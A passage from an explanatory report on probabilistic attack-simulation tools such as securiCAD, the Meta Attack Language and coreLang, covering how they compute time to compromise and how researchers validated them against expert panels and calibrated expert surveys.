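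securiCAD's main advance over P2CySeMoL was its output, a time to compromise that takes all possible attack paths into account. Adding the times for the two exploits with a rate of 0.2 gives the attacker a 26% chance of finishing both by day five, 59% by day ten and 91% by day 20. The days count from the start of the attack, so a company can compare them with the time its security team needs to detect an intruder.

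Ekstedt and colleagues list scenario comparison as one of the tool's main benefits. The user changes a defense in the model, recalculates and sees how the times change. Suppose a new protection halves the rate of one of the two exploits. The attacker's chance of success falls from 26% to 15% by day five, from 59% to 40% by day ten and from 91% to 75% by day 20. Whether this reduction justifies the protection's cost depends on how long an intruder would go unnoticed.

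CORDIS's *Foreseeing the future of cyber security*, an article on the EU-funded project that supported securiCAD's development, describes version 1.2.0 of the tool. This version could display the critical attack paths to a target, identify important vulnerabilities along them and suggest remedies. Users could also save groups of assets as reusable components, which reduced the work of modelling. The article's claim that securiCAD "discovers all vulnerabilities" is overstated, since the tool can find only weaknesses that its library covers in systems that the user has modelled.

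Displaying the paths together helps a user find choke points, where many paths converge. If most paths to a database pass through one login server, protecting that server may achieve more than closing several of the paths. But securiCAD shows only the highly probable paths, as Mao and colleagues note. A less likely path around the login server may stay hidden until the user protects the server and reruns the calculation.

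The graphs were also hard to read. Taking over a client program, for instance, involved five steps: finding an exploit, deploying it, getting past intrusion detection, getting past anti-malware software and compromising the client. Mao and colleagues let users merge the middle three into "Deploy exploit", or all five into a single step. Two security experts who knew securiCAD helped refine the merged steps, and about 90% of 24 students agreed that the new names fitted. Mao and colleagues called their evaluation "rather weak", and it covered only whether people could understand the graphs, not whether the attacks in them were correct.

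### From foreseeti to Google

Google bought Foreseeti in 2022 (KTH, *Foreseeti*). In *At Next ’22, introducing new capabilities for secure transformations* (2022), Google Cloud confirmed the purchase and announced that it would build the technology into Security Command Center, which customers use to manage the security of their cloud systems. Makhija and Lagerström (2023), in *Why (and how) Google Cloud is adding attack path simulation to Security Command Center*, write that Google's attack path simulation technology "comes from Foreseeti". Lagerström also co-wrote the securiCAD paper.

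According to Google Cloud's *Security Command Center release notes* (2026), the simulation is still part of the product, in a component called Risk Engine that Google was extending as recently as May 2026. The link between KTH's research and the current service is therefore well documented, but it is unclear from the announcements whether Google kept securiCAD's attack library or any of its probabilities.

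The tool is now used quite differently. A securiCAD user described an architecture, which might exist only on paper. Google's software already has access to the customer's cloud configuration and known vulnerabilities. According to Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths*, the software repeats the simulations about every six hours, without anyone having to draw a model. Customers can designate up to 1,000 resources as valuable, including AI models and training pipelines.

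The software scores each resource by multiplying the share of simulated attacks on it that succeed by a value the customer assigns: 10 for high priority, 5 for medium and 1 for low. A high-priority database that the attacker reaches in 30% of the simulations scores 3. One that the attacker reaches in 10% scores 1, the same as a low-priority server that the attacker reaches in every simulation. The score is useful for deciding what to fix first, but readers need to know the priority to work out the probability from it.

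The simulated attacker always starts from the public internet. The scores leave out insiders, unpublished vulnerabilities and third-party infrastructure, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a resource is safe. The scores also no longer include the time to compromise. A customer can see that attackers reach a database in 30% of the simulations, but not whether they would need an afternoon or three months.

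## The Meta Attack Language: writing attack logic once for a whole domain

CySeMoL, P2CySeMoL and the first securiCAD each had a single library of assets and attacks, which the developers had written into the program. Users could model any number of servers but couldn't add a new kind of machine. Katsikeas, Johnson and colleagues, who wanted to simulate attacks on cars, call this a "static implementation" in *Probabilistic Modeling and Simulation of Vehicular Cyber Attacks*. A modern car has up to 80 electronic control units, small computers that operate parts such as the brakes and the engine. An attacker on the network between them can misuse the network's error handling to make a healthy unit disconnect. A library for power companies doesn't need to include such units or attacks.

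In 2018, Johnson and colleagues proposed the Meta Attack Language (MAL), in which experts can write a separate library for each field. According to KTH's *MAL (the Meta Attack Language)*, the objects of interest and the attacks on them differ significantly between fields such as cloud systems and embedded systems. The libraries can share the software that generates the attack graph and calculates the times, so a new field doesn't need a new tool.

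### Three layers

*Containment Strategy Formalism in a Probabilistic Threat Modelling Framework* (Fahlander, Ekstedt and colleagues) distinguishes three layers. MAL is a notation for declaring assets, attack steps and defenses, with no specific assets or attacks built in. An attack language is a library written in MAL for one field. It defines asset types, such as servers, and rules about them, for example that an attacker who controls a server can read the data on it. The third layer is the instance model of a particular organisation.

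In CySeMoL, the PRM template did the job that an attack language does now. But changing that template meant changing the tool, whereas an attack language is a text file that outsiders can read, correct and extend.

### A small attack language

The fragment below is invented but follows the notation of an example in *A probabilistic attack simulation language for the IT domain*, by Katsikeas, Hacks and colleagues. Text after a double slash is a comment.

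```
category Office {
  asset Server {
    | attemptConnect              // OR step, takes no time
      -> connect
    | connect [Exponential(0.1)]  // OR step, 10 days on average
      -> access
    | authenticate                // OR step, any one password is enough
      -> access
    & access                      // AND step, needs connect and authenticate
  }
  asset Password {
    | attemptGuess
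      -> guess
    & guess [Exponential(0.2)]    // 5 days on average
      -> server.authenticate      // leads to a step on the linked server
    # lockout [Bernoulli(0.7)]    // defense, active with probability 0.7
      -> guess                    // blocks guessing when active
  }
}
associations {
  Server [server] 1 <-- Login --> * [passwords] Password
}
```

A vertical bar marks an OR step, an ampersand an AND step, and a hash sign a defense. An arrow leads from a step to whatever it makes possible, or from a defense to the step it blocks. The square brackets after a step contain the distribution of the time it takes, here exponential with the rate given per day. The last lines define an association in which a server can have any number of passwords and each password belongs to exactly one server. It also defines the name "server", which the guessing rule uses to get from a password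 to the machine it opens.

The OR step "authenticate" is needed between guessing a password and "access" because "access" is an AND step, which requires all of its parents. If the guessing steps led straight to "access", an attacker would have to guess both passwords on a server that has two. With "authenticate" in between, one is enough. Leaving out this step is an easy mistake to miss, because a test model with a single password gives the right answer either way.

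### From the code to the graph

Wideł, Hacks and colleagues published a formal description of MAL in 2023. KTH's *Welcome to the home of the Meta Attack Language (MAL)* lists it and the 2018 paper as the two papers on MAL itself. Generating a graph is simple enough to follow by hand. For every object in the instance model, the software copies each attack step and defense of that object's type, then draws the arrows. If a rule names a step on the same asset, the arrow stays within the object. If a rule goes through an association, the software draws an arrow to every object that the modeller has linked in that way.

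Suppose an office has three servers with two passwords each. The fragment defines four steps for each server, and two steps and one defense for each password, so the graph has 3 × 4 + 6 × 3 = 30 nodes. The six arrows in the code become 27 in the graph. If the office buys a fourth server, the engineer adds it to the instance model without changing the code.

A rule can follow several associations in a row. In an example from *A Method for Assigning Probability Distributions in Attack Simulation Languages* (Xiong, Hacks and Lagerström, 2021), a user opens a malicious link, and the rule leads from the user to the computer, then to its operating system, and then to every service running on it. Asset types can also inherit from each other. A Windows type that extends a general operating system type gets all of its attack steps and defenses, so the designer only writes what is specific to Windows.

 

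Where a designer puts a defense affects the results, because the software samples each copy independently, as P2CySeMoL did with port security. In the fragment, each password has its own lockout, which blocks an account after too many wrong guesses. On a server with two passwords, at least one lacks a lockout in 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the runs. If the server instead had a single lockout that blocked guessing for all its passwords, the figure would be 30%.

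### Calculating the time to compromise

The distributions in the code give each step's local time to compromise, which is the time for that step alone. The global time to compromise runs from the start of the attack. The software calculates it from the local times as follows:

T(OR step) = earliest T among its parents + local time

T(AND step) = latest T among its parents + local time

If an active defense blocks a step, that step's time is infinite. Each Monte Carlo run applies these rules, working forward from the attacker's starting point. *System Attack Modeling Techniques Critical Information Infrastructure* describes this calculation as a shortest-path problem, like finding the quickest route on a road map. The attacker can reach an OR step through any one of the steps leading to it, just as a driver can enter a town by any road. An AND step has no equivalent on the map, because the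 attacker must first complete every step leading to it.

Suppose that a server in the fragment has one password and no lockout, and that the attacker starts both attempts on day zero. Connecting takes 10 days on average and guessing the password takes 5, and the two times are independent and exponentially distributed. If "access" were an OR step, the attacker would get in as soon as either attempt succeeded. The rate for the first success is the sum of the two rates, 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 per day, so the mean time to access would be 1/0.3, or about 3.33 days.

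But "access" is an AND step, so the attacker has to wait for the slower attempt. In every run, the earlier and later times add up to the connecting time plus the guessing time, so their means do too. The later time therefore has a mean of 5 + 10 − 3.33 = 11.67 days. Typing a vertical bar instead of an ampersand would cut this mean by more than two thirds.

Applying the rule to the averages instead of the distributions gives 5 days for the OR step and 10 for the AND step. The first figure is too high and the second too low because the route that is slower on average finishes first in one run out of three. The errors grow with the number of parents. With ten independent routes that average 5 days each, this shortcut still gives 5 days for both kinds of step, while the correct means are half a day for OR and 14.6 days for AND. A large network offers many alternative routes, so the shortcut could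 make it look far safer than it is.

### An attacker who does everything at once

The rule describes an attacker who works on every available step at the same time. Xiong and colleagues describe rational attackers as choosing the shortest path, but in the simulation that path depends on times the software has already drawn, and a real attacker can't know in advance which attempt will take an hour and which a month. Trying everything at once gives the same result without foresight, but requires people or automation. A lone intruder who does one thing at a time would need, on average, 5 days for the OR step in the example, by staying with the faster route, and 15 days for the AND step.

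The simulation also assumes that the attacker keeps all access gained, so nobody resets a stolen password or takes a compromised server offline. Fahlander and colleagues represent such responses by changing the instance model after the intrusion, for example by detaching a server from its network, and recalculating. A response protects an attack step if it increases the time to compromise, and protects it completely if that time becomes infinite. They note that locking a user's account may achieve little if the intruder has had time to create another one, so a model that only removes the account would overstate the benefit.

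Later tools let both the attacker and the defender act. In KTH's MAL Simulator, programs for the two sides play against each other on the attack graph. Engström, Nebbione and Ekstedt (2025), in *Modeling and Simulating with Adversary-driven System Architecture Dynamics*, address the problem that an attacker's actions can change the architecture. An intruder who creates an account or opens a new connection adds something that wasn't in the instance model when the software generated the attack graph.

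### coreLang

Offices, control systems and cars all have software that runs on machines, communicates over networks and uses accounts with privileges. Katsikeas and colleagues thought rewriting these basics for every field was a waste of effort, so they wrote them once, in coreLang. They held weekly two-hour workshops for five months with staff from foreseeti, who had more than five years of experience with securiCAD. The first version, from 2020, has six asset categories.

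| Category | Main assets | Examples of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| System | Hardware, applications, physical locations | Log in, run code, deny service |
| Vulnerability | Flaws and exploits for them | Abuse a flaw in an application |
| User | People | Phishing |
| Identity and access management | Identities, credentials | Steal or guess credentials, assume someone's privileges |
| Data resources | Information, data | Read, write, delete |
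| Networking | Networks, firewalls, connections | Reach exposed applications, move to a neighbouring network |

coreLang has no asset type for an operating system. Windows is an Application, and so is Microsoft Word, and the modeller links them to show that Windows runs Word. The same type covers a virtual machine with a guest operating system inside it, to any depth. An attacker with access to an application automatically gets access to every application that it runs, so whoever controls Windows also controls Word. In the other direction, an attacker in Word can only connect to Windows locally, and needs a vulnerability or credentials to take it over.

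Normally, an attacker has to connect to an application and authenticate before getting access. An attacker who can run code in the application doesn't have to authenticate, and also assumes the identity under which the application runs. A flaw in an application that runs with an administrator's privileges therefore lets the attacker reach more of the graph than the same flaw in an application with few privileges, even though the modeller hasn't given it a higher severity.

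Traffic can cross a firewall only where the modeller has attached a connection to it. The firewall is also a machine that can have vulnerabilities, and an attacker who takes it over bypasses all its rules. Tools that treat a firewall only as a list of permitted connections leave out this route.

coreLang can't list every possible attack, so it includes generic vulnerabilities with different levels of impact, and exploits with different levels of complexity. A modeller can use them to represent flaws that were unknown when the language was written. But the modeller has to decide which applications have a vulnerability, and an application without one is immune to this kind of attack in the model.

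To try out the language, Katsikeas and colleagues modelled part of a cyberattack on the Ukrainian power grid, using an analysis published in 2016. In the simulation, the attacker emails a Word document with a malicious payload, and a user opens it. A flaw in Word gives the attacker control of the program, and a flaw in Windows gives control of the workstation. A text file there contains the credentials for a second workstation in the same office, where the attacker finds the credentials for a remote-access connection. That connection leads to the operators' control screen, from which the attacker can send commands to the grid.

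The simulated path matched the published analysis, so coreLang could express this attack. The match doesn't show that an analyst would have found the path beforehand, because the researchers already knew about the stored passwords and vulnerable programs and included them in the model. A company that doesn't know it has a text file full of passwords will leave that file out of its model.

Katsikeas and colleagues left defenses against the attacks in the first version to later work. Until then, users might have to change the assets in the model to test a security measure. KTH has since revised coreLang and mapped it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Researchers have also compared coreLang's results with the judgments of security experts. *Towards Automated Attack Simulations of BPMN-based Processes* applies it to models of business processes, in which the assets at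 risk are steps in a company's work.

### enterpriseLang and other attack languages

Writing an attack language starts with identifying the relevant assets in a field and the associations between them, according to *Towards Automated Attack Simulations of BPMN-based Processes* (2021). For enterpriseLang, which covers company IT, the KTH researchers took the assets, associations, attacks and defenses from the enterprise part of MITRE ATT&CK. The language has 22 asset types, including browsers, routers and webcams, with 266 attack steps and 41 defenses. Other languages include vehicleLang for cars and powerLang for the IT and control systems of the power sector.

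A catalogue of real techniques helps with coverage, but the designers still have to connect the steps correctly. The enterpriseLang excerpt that Xiong and colleagues print lacks a collecting step like "authenticate" in the fragment above, so a malicious link in a browser leads directly to an AND step in which the user opens it. Under the AND rule, someone with two browsers would have to receive a malicious link in both before the attack could continue, which means that installing a second browser would protect the user in the model.

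### Where the distributions come from

Many attack languages have probability distributions for only a few steps. In the original enterpriseLang, an attack succeeded immediately unless a defense was active, in which case it never succeeded. Katsikeas and colleagues state that coreLang isn't meant to supply correct probabilities, and leave that to separate work or to the languages that build on it. In vehicleLang, the time to get past a car's intrusion detection system has an exponential distribution with a rate of 6.13, which averages about four hours if the unit is days. Katsikeas and colleagues took the distribution from two papers published in 2012, seven years before vehicleLang.

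Xiong and colleagues wanted a systematic method. They used the name of each attack step and defense in enterpriseLang as a search term and looked for publications that stated how long the attack takes or how often it succeeds. They gave each source a credibility between 0 and 1:

C = 1 − (1 − P(type)) × (1 − P(age))

P(type) ranges from 0.9 for a book to 0.2 for a blog, and P(age) from 0.75 for a source less than a year old to 0.25 for one older than five years. A blog post between one and five years old gets a credibility of 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A new blog post scores 0.80, slightly more than the 0.78 of a technical report more than five years old. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they set the P(type) and P(age) values without further research. When several sources give a value for the same step, the method averages those values, weighted by credibility.

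Xiong and colleagues' worked example is process injection, in which an attacker runs malicious code inside another program. Two blog posts described attacks that took 11 and three minutes, and a third source reported that process injection had affected 35% of organisations. From these, they derived the distribution Exponential(205.7) × Bernoulli(0.35). The attack succeeds in 35% of the runs, after seven minutes on average, and never succeeds in the rest.

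The seven minutes are the average of the two times, but the published formula averages the parameters of the distributions, which are rates. Eleven minutes corresponds to a rate of 130.9 per day and three minutes to 480, so the average rate is 305.5 and the mean time is 4.7 minutes. The difference hardly matters for an attack that takes minutes, but for one that takes three weeks according to one source and 11 according to another, averaging the times gives seven weeks and averaging the rates gives less than five.

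The 35% is a more serious problem. It is the share of organisations that had encountered process injection, whereas the simulation needs the probability that an attempt succeeds. If attackers tried it at only four organisations in ten and nearly always succeeded, about 35% would be affected, but the right probability for the model would be close to 90%. Using 35% would then make the attack look much harder than it is.

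How a time limit is encoded can also change the distribution's meaning. In another illustration, Xiong and colleagues suppose that an attack has a 71.2% chance of succeeding within one day, and represent this as Bernoulli(0.712) × Exponential(1). But an exponential time with a mean of one day is shorter than one day in only 63% of cases. The distribution therefore gives the attack a 45% chance of succeeding within a day, and a 71.2% chance only if the attacker has unlimited time.

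The search produced 120 usable sources, nearly half of them blogs. They covered 198 of the 266 attack steps but only 12 of the 41 defenses, with about three sources per value. The remaining 68 attack steps and 29 defenses have no sourced distribution. If these keep their original settings, the attacks take no time and the defenses never fail when active. The simulated attacker is then too fast on some routes and cannot succeed on others, and these errors may not cancel out.

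Xiong and colleagues compared the old and new versions on a model of a password-spraying campaign, in which attackers try common passwords on many accounts. When multi-factor authentication required a second proof of identity besides the password, the attacker had no chance of obtaining a user's rights in the old version, but up to a 29% chance within 26 days in the new one. A defense that can fail is surely more realistic. To support the 29% figure, they cite a report that 29% of users submitted their credentials after clicking on a phishing link. But an attacker with those credentials would still have to get past the second proof of identity, so the two percentages measure different things. The report also doesn't test the 26-day figure.

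## Comparing the tools with panels of security experts

Small errors multiply along an attack path, so a tool with sensible rules and well-sourced probabilities can still produce bad results. The KTH group has therefore also tested the tools' results, usually by comparing them with the answers of security professionals given the same problem.

### The CySeMoL Turing test

Sommestad, Ekstedt and Holm evaluated CySeMoL with what they called a Turing test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether an interrogator could tell its written answers from a person's. Five penetration testers and CySeMoL each supplied solutions to nine cases. Two evaluators, who didn't know who or what had produced each solution, rated them on a five-point scale but didn't have to identify which came from CySeMoL.

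Three novices also took part, to check whether the ratings measured security expertise. If so, novices should score clearly lower than professionals. A good score for CySeMoL would be little evidence of expertise if novices scored about as well as professionals.

| Participant | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Five penetration testers | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| CySeMoL | 2.8 |
| Three novices | 2.2 to 2.5 |

CySeMoL's mean score is within the experts' range and higher than all three novices' scores. Sommestad, Ekstedt and Holm concluded that its assessments are comparable to those of a security professional. That is a fair reading of the averages, but the novices' scores make it less impressive than it sounds.

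The lowest-scoring expert received 1.8, less than any of the three novices. This person may have been careless or had little experience with the kind of system in the cases. If so, "as good as an expert" is a modest standard. Alternatively, the evaluators may have rewarded something other than skill, such as a familiar attack or a tidy explanation, which would make the scores a poor measure of anyone's ability, including the tool's.

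The test had too few participants to establish that the evaluators could tell experts from novices. The lowest-ranked of the five experts placed below all three novices. Even if the other four experts placed above every novice, the experts won only 12 of the 15 pairings between an expert and a novice. If experts and novices were equally able, the experts would do at least that well by chance one time in eight.

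CySeMoL's lead over the best novice is 0.3 points. If both evaluators rated all nine of its solutions, that is a total of about five points across 18 ratings, so lowering five of those ratings by one point each would have erased the lead.

### What two evaluators can establish

The two evaluators also disagreed about CySeMoL, giving it mean scores of about 2.2 and 3.3. This 1.1-point gap is more than three times the tool's lead over the best novice and about three-quarters of the 1.5-point gap between the best and worst experts.

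How much this difference between the evaluators matters depends on its cause. If one evaluator was simply stricter with everyone, the order of the participants stays the same. But if the evaluators had different ideas of what makes a good solution, the order depends on who does the rating, and another pair might have placed CySeMoL level with the novices or above all five experts.

We can learn very little about evaluators in general from two people. Their mean scores were 2.2 and 3.3, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the average score from a large group of similar evaluators is 2.8 plus or minus 7, on a scale that spans only four points. Adding more cases would measure these two people's views more precisely but give no information about anyone else's.

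Still, two evaluators can catch a gross failure. If CySeMoL had sent attackers through firewalls that block them, or missed an open route that all five testers found, both evaluators would probably have marked it down heavily. One of them gave it a mean of 3.3, and no expert averaged more than that overall. Such a score would be unlikely if the output looked absurd to a professional. I therefore don't dismiss the test, but it is far too small to rank CySeMoL against the five testers.

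### P2CySeMoL and an industrial control system

Holm and colleagues report that they validated P2CySeMoL at two levels, using literature, domain experts, surveys, observations, experiments and case studies. A component-level test checks one part of the tool, such as its estimate of how often password guessing succeeds. A system-level test checks the result for a whole architecture.

A tool can pass a test of its probabilities for individual attack steps and fail a test of its probabilities for whole attack paths, or the reverse. Suppose a path requires three attacks that each succeed half the time, and the tool has all three probabilities right. If the attacks exploit the same flaw, they succeed or fail together, so an attacker completes all three with probability 50%, but a tool that treats them as independent calculates 12.5%. Errors in individual steps can also cancel out. If two steps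 each have a true probability of 0.4 and the tool uses 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, it still gets the correct 0.16 for the path. The error becomes visible only when an attacker finds a way around the second step, because the tool then reports 80% instead of 40%.

A student thesis, *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, repeated the Turing test with P2CySeMoL. ABB Enterprise Software and members of the team that developed the tool collaborated on the thesis, which used a generic model of a real SCADA system. Four security experts and P2CySeMoL each produced attack paths for the same scenario, and a fifth expert, who worked for ABB, graded the paths by how probable they seemed. The thesis concluded that, within the limits of the study, P2CySeMoL's attack paths were as probable as the experts'.

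All the attack paths were in a standard form, which made it harder to recognise the tool by its style. The evaluator was the company's own expert, who probably knew its control systems better than an outsider would. But with only one evaluator, there is no way to tell how much a second would have disagreed, and evaluators in the CySeMoL test disagreed substantially.

The finding of no difference is also weak because the test could hardly have detected one. If five contributors are equally good, each has a one in five chance of coming last, so even a last place for P2CySeMoL would have been poor evidence that it was worse than the experts.

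Grading by perceived probability also favours familiar attacks. Some intruders succeed because they take a route that the defenders thought unlikely and left open. If the tool found such a route, an evaluator who shared the defenders' view would mark the tool down for a correct answer.

The thesis describes its result as consistent with the earlier CySeMoL result. That adds some support, but less than a test of an unrelated tool would, because P2CySeMoL may have inherited CySeMoL's mistakes.

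### coreLang against experts and training data

Katsikeas, Rencelj Ling and colleagues (2024) added a standard for coreLang that didn't depend on an evaluator's opinion. In *Empirical evaluation of a threat modeling language as a cybersecurity assessment tool*, they tried to falsify the language by looking for evidence that its results are wrong. If a serious attempt fails, there is more reason to trust the language, though this doesn't prove it correct.

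According to the project page *coreLang validation*, the researchers compared the simulations with assessments by human security experts, data from penetration testing training, and random guesses. They expected the simulations to be at least as correct as the experts on average, especially for complex systems. This expectation is reasonable because a person can trace the attacks on a few machines without help, but is likely to overlook some routes through a few hundred.

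The results agreed with the main part of that hypothesis. Katsikeas and colleagues found that, on average, the simulations' assessments were better than the experts', and both were significantly better than random guessing. Some experts did better than the simulations on particular questions.

This is stronger evidence than either Turing test provides, because a record of what attackers managed to do is independent of what the profession believes, while an evaluator may share the experts' mistakes. *Evaluating the Correctness of a Domain-Specific Threat Modeling Language*, a short earlier paper on the experiment, describes comparing the simulations and the experts' opinions with "real-world data".

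The result is limited by its data, which come from systems built for penetration testing practice. Such systems usually contain a deliberate way in, so an assessor who expects every system to be exploitable will do well on them but will be too pessimistic about a well-run company network. The result also supports coreLang's rules about which attacks lead to which others more than it supports any specific probability, because the language's designers left getting the probabilities right to other work.

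Random guessing is an easy standard to beat. Suppose, as an invented example, that assessors estimate the probability that each attack succeeds, and that 80% of the attacks in the data do. A common measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Someone who picks numbers between 0 and 1 at random scores 0.33 on average, while someone who answers 80% every time, without looking at the systems, scores 0.16. To show that an assessor has understood an architecture, a test has to compare the assessor's score with the score from always answering 80%.

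The comparison with experts is more demanding, but its meaning depends on how many experts a company could consult. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time and four experts put the probability at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Their average error is 20 percentage points. A tool that estimates 60% is off by 10, so it beats the average expert. But the mean of the four estimates is 50%, which is exactly right. A tool that outperforms a typical consultant may still do worse than a panel whose members pool their answers. For a small company that can afford only one consultant, the relevant comparison is with a typical expert.

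*Development and validation of coreLang* (Katsikeas, Buhaiu and colleagues, 2024) deals with the language itself. It appeared in November 2024 in *Computers & Security*, which had published the comparison with experts in May. Katsikeas and Ekstedt co-wrote both papers and belong to the group that created coreLang, so the second paper isn't an outside check on the first. CySeMoL's Turing test wasn't independent either, because the tool's developers ran it. Developers know which systems their tool handles well, and this can influence which cases they choose even if they don't intend to mislead. A replication by researchers with no part in the tools would be worth more than another study by the same group.

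Katsikeas's doctoral thesis, *Developing and validating domain specific languages for cyberattack modeling and simulations* (2026), goes further and presents coreLang and a language for vehicles as tools professionals can use to "express, analyze, and predict" the behaviour of cyberattacks. The comparison with experts and training data is more relevant evidence for prediction than the reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid attack, because the researchers already knew the path of that attack.

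### enterpriseLang without an expert panel

In *A Method for Quality Assessment of Threat Modeling Languages*, Xiong, Hacks and Lagerström (2021) evaluated enterpriseLang as if it were ordinary software. They compared its development with established guidelines for designing such languages and found, among other gaps, that the developers hadn't involved its intended users. They also measured how much of the language its existing test cases cover.

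| Part of enterpriseLang | Share covered by test cases |
|---|---|
| Assets with at least one attack step reached | 94.7% |
| Assets with every attack step reached | 10.5% |
| Attack steps | 44.4% |
| Arrows | 64.2% |
| Defenses | about 0% |

The figure for defenses is so low because every test case had all defenses switched off, to allow long attack paths. Such tests can't reveal an error like P2CySeMoL's password bug, which appears only when a defense is on.

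Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their method evaluates the language from the developer's side and can't discover missing functions, so they suggest also consulting experts. Even full coverage would leave the probabilities untested. A test case can confirm that a malicious link lets an attacker run code on a computer, but not that this happens in 30% of attempts.

### Plausible answers and correct probabilities

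A tool's probabilities are calibrated if attacks it gives a 10% chance succeed about 10% of the time. Neither Turing test measured this. The evaluators judged whether solutions seemed good or attack paths seemed probable, and a professional can find a path believable without knowing whether it works 20% of the time or 2%.

Agreement with experts is particularly weak evidence for CySeMoL, because its uncertain probabilities came largely from surveys of experts. If the profession overestimates how often an attack succeeds, the survey respondents and the evaluators are likely to make the same mistake. For example, if professionals believe that an exploit works 50% of the time when the true rate is 20%, a panel would prefer a tool that uses 50% to one that uses the correct figure.

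On a path with three such exploits, the tool the panel approved calculates 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the correct one 0.2³, or 0.8%. Suppose a successful attack would cost the company 10 million euros and a new defense would halve the probability of success. The approved tool would put the average saving at 625,000 euros per attempted attack, but the true saving is 40,000 euros. If the company expects one attempt and the defense costs 100,000 euros, a company relying on the approved tool would buy a defense that costs more than it saves.

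Defenders of expert comparisons can argue that a better test is rarely available, because few attacks succeed against any one architecture and a company can't wait for a series of intrusions before deciding how to protect itself. Without a tool, the company would ask a consultant, whose probabilities are also unchecked. If the tool's answers are about as good as the consultant's, the company gains a way to assess ten alternative designs in an afternoon.

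This is a good reason to use a tool where a company would otherwise rely on one expert's opinion, but it isn't evidence that the tool's percentages are more accurate than the expert's. A manager who would hesitate to base a budget on a consultant's estimate of "about 12%" should be just as hesitant when the figure comes from software.

How hard it is to observe outcomes also depends on the probability. In an example like the VIKING Consortium's, one architecture has a 10% chance of a successful attack and another has a 30% chance. If 20 independent penetration testers each spent a week attacking the same one, four or more successes would suggest that it was the weaker architecture. This rule would be right almost nine times out of ten, whichever architecture they attacked. A research programme could afford twenty weeks of professional work, though a company would find it expensive.

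The same approach is impractical for the 1% path to the engineering server. Even if 100 testers in a row failed, the result would only rule out a success rate above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Those attempts would take one tester roughly two years, and the network would change long before they were finished. The reply is therefore largely correct for well-protected assets.

Individual attack steps are much easier to check. If a company sends a harmless test message to 200 employees and 30% fall for it, the company has measured that rate in a day, with a standard error of about three percentage points. Exercises in which attackers work against a monitored network can supply similar data for technical attacks. At one such exercise, Baltic Cyber Shield, researchers compared experts' estimates with what the attackers achieved.

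## Expert estimates against observed attacks at Baltic Cyber Shield

Baltic Cyber Shield let the KTH group check the kind of expert estimate that CySeMoL relies on. The group ran five surveys, each with 4 to 165 respondents, to fill the uncertain entries in CySeMoL's tables. In four of them, it combined the answers using Cooke's classical method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

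The largest survey covered intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of an attack and alert the people who run the network. In *Quantifying the Effectivenness of Intrusion Detection Systems in Operation through Domain Experts*, Sommestad, Holm and colleagues (2014) asked 165 experts to assess 24 arrangements of these systems against remote code execution. The experts judged that having an intrusion detection system at all matters most, followed by tuning it to its environment.

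In *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects*, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) asked experts how long a penetration tester would need to find an unpublished software flaw in 16 kinds of project, which differed in four security measures. The experts thought two weeks was enough in every case for at least an even chance of finding a severe flaw, and none of the measures made a striking difference to their estimates. A tool based on these estimates should give the measures little credit. If the estimates are wrong, a company that follows the tool will neglect measures that work, and it won't be able to detect the mistake from the tool's output.

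### Cooke's classical method

In the classical model, researchers first ask experts test questions from their own field, to which the researchers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how the replies are used to calculate a weight for each expert.

An expert answers each question with a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low value, a 5% chance that it is above the high value, and an equal chance that it is above or below the middle value. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. From lowest to highest, these should contain the true value in 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the questions.

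The calibration score measures how well an expert's record fits those shares. Let M be the number of test questions, pᵢ the expected share for interval i, and sᵢ the share of true values that fell there. The mismatch is

D = 2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability that an expert whose stated percentages were right would show a mismatch at least this large by chance alone. Researchers approximate it using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

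An expert can protect this score by giving very wide ranges, which are useless to anyone making a decision. The method therefore also has an information score, which is higher for more concentrated answers. For a single question it is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the fraction of the whole scale that interval i covers. The researchers average it over the questions and multiply the average by the calibration score. Each expert's weight is that product divided by the sum of all the experts' products.

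Suppose two experts, Ann and Bo, each answer ten test questions about percentages, such as the share of employees who opened a deceptive message. Ann gives wider ranges than Bo.

| | Ann | Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Typical answer (low, middle, high) | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
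| Product | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

Bo's answers are about twice as informative as Ann's, but the true value was outside his range four times, when it should have been about once. The researchers then ask both experts for the success rate of an attack, which nobody has measured. If Ann's answer has a mean of 40% and Bo's 80%, the weighted result is 48%, compared with 60% for a plain average. If the true value had been outside Bo's range six times, three times on each side, his calibration score would be 0.002 and his weight less than 1%. Researchers can also give zero weight to any expert whose calibration score is below a set minimum.

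With so few questions, the scores are crude. The highest possible calibration score on ten questions is 0.83, because ten true values can't split into exactly 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Hanea and Nane also describe an expert whose middle value was exactly right four times. The method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower interval, so this expert's calibration score was 0.39, while an expert with otherwise identical answers scored 0.83. If Ann's calibration score fell in the same way and her information score stayed the same, her weight would drop from 80% to 65%. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences and recommend at least 15 test questions for most studies.

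Testing experts is still worthwhile. Of 322 experts in older studies from many fields, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05, the level at which statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis. In 63 studies with at least ten test questions, Hanea and Nane found that weighting experts by performance gave clearly better calibration than weighting them equally in 51% of cases, about the same in 41% and worse in 8%. This comparison favours performance weighting because the same questions were used to set the weights and score the results, but Hanea and Nane cite other work in which the advantage held on new questions.

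### Fifteen estimates before the exercise

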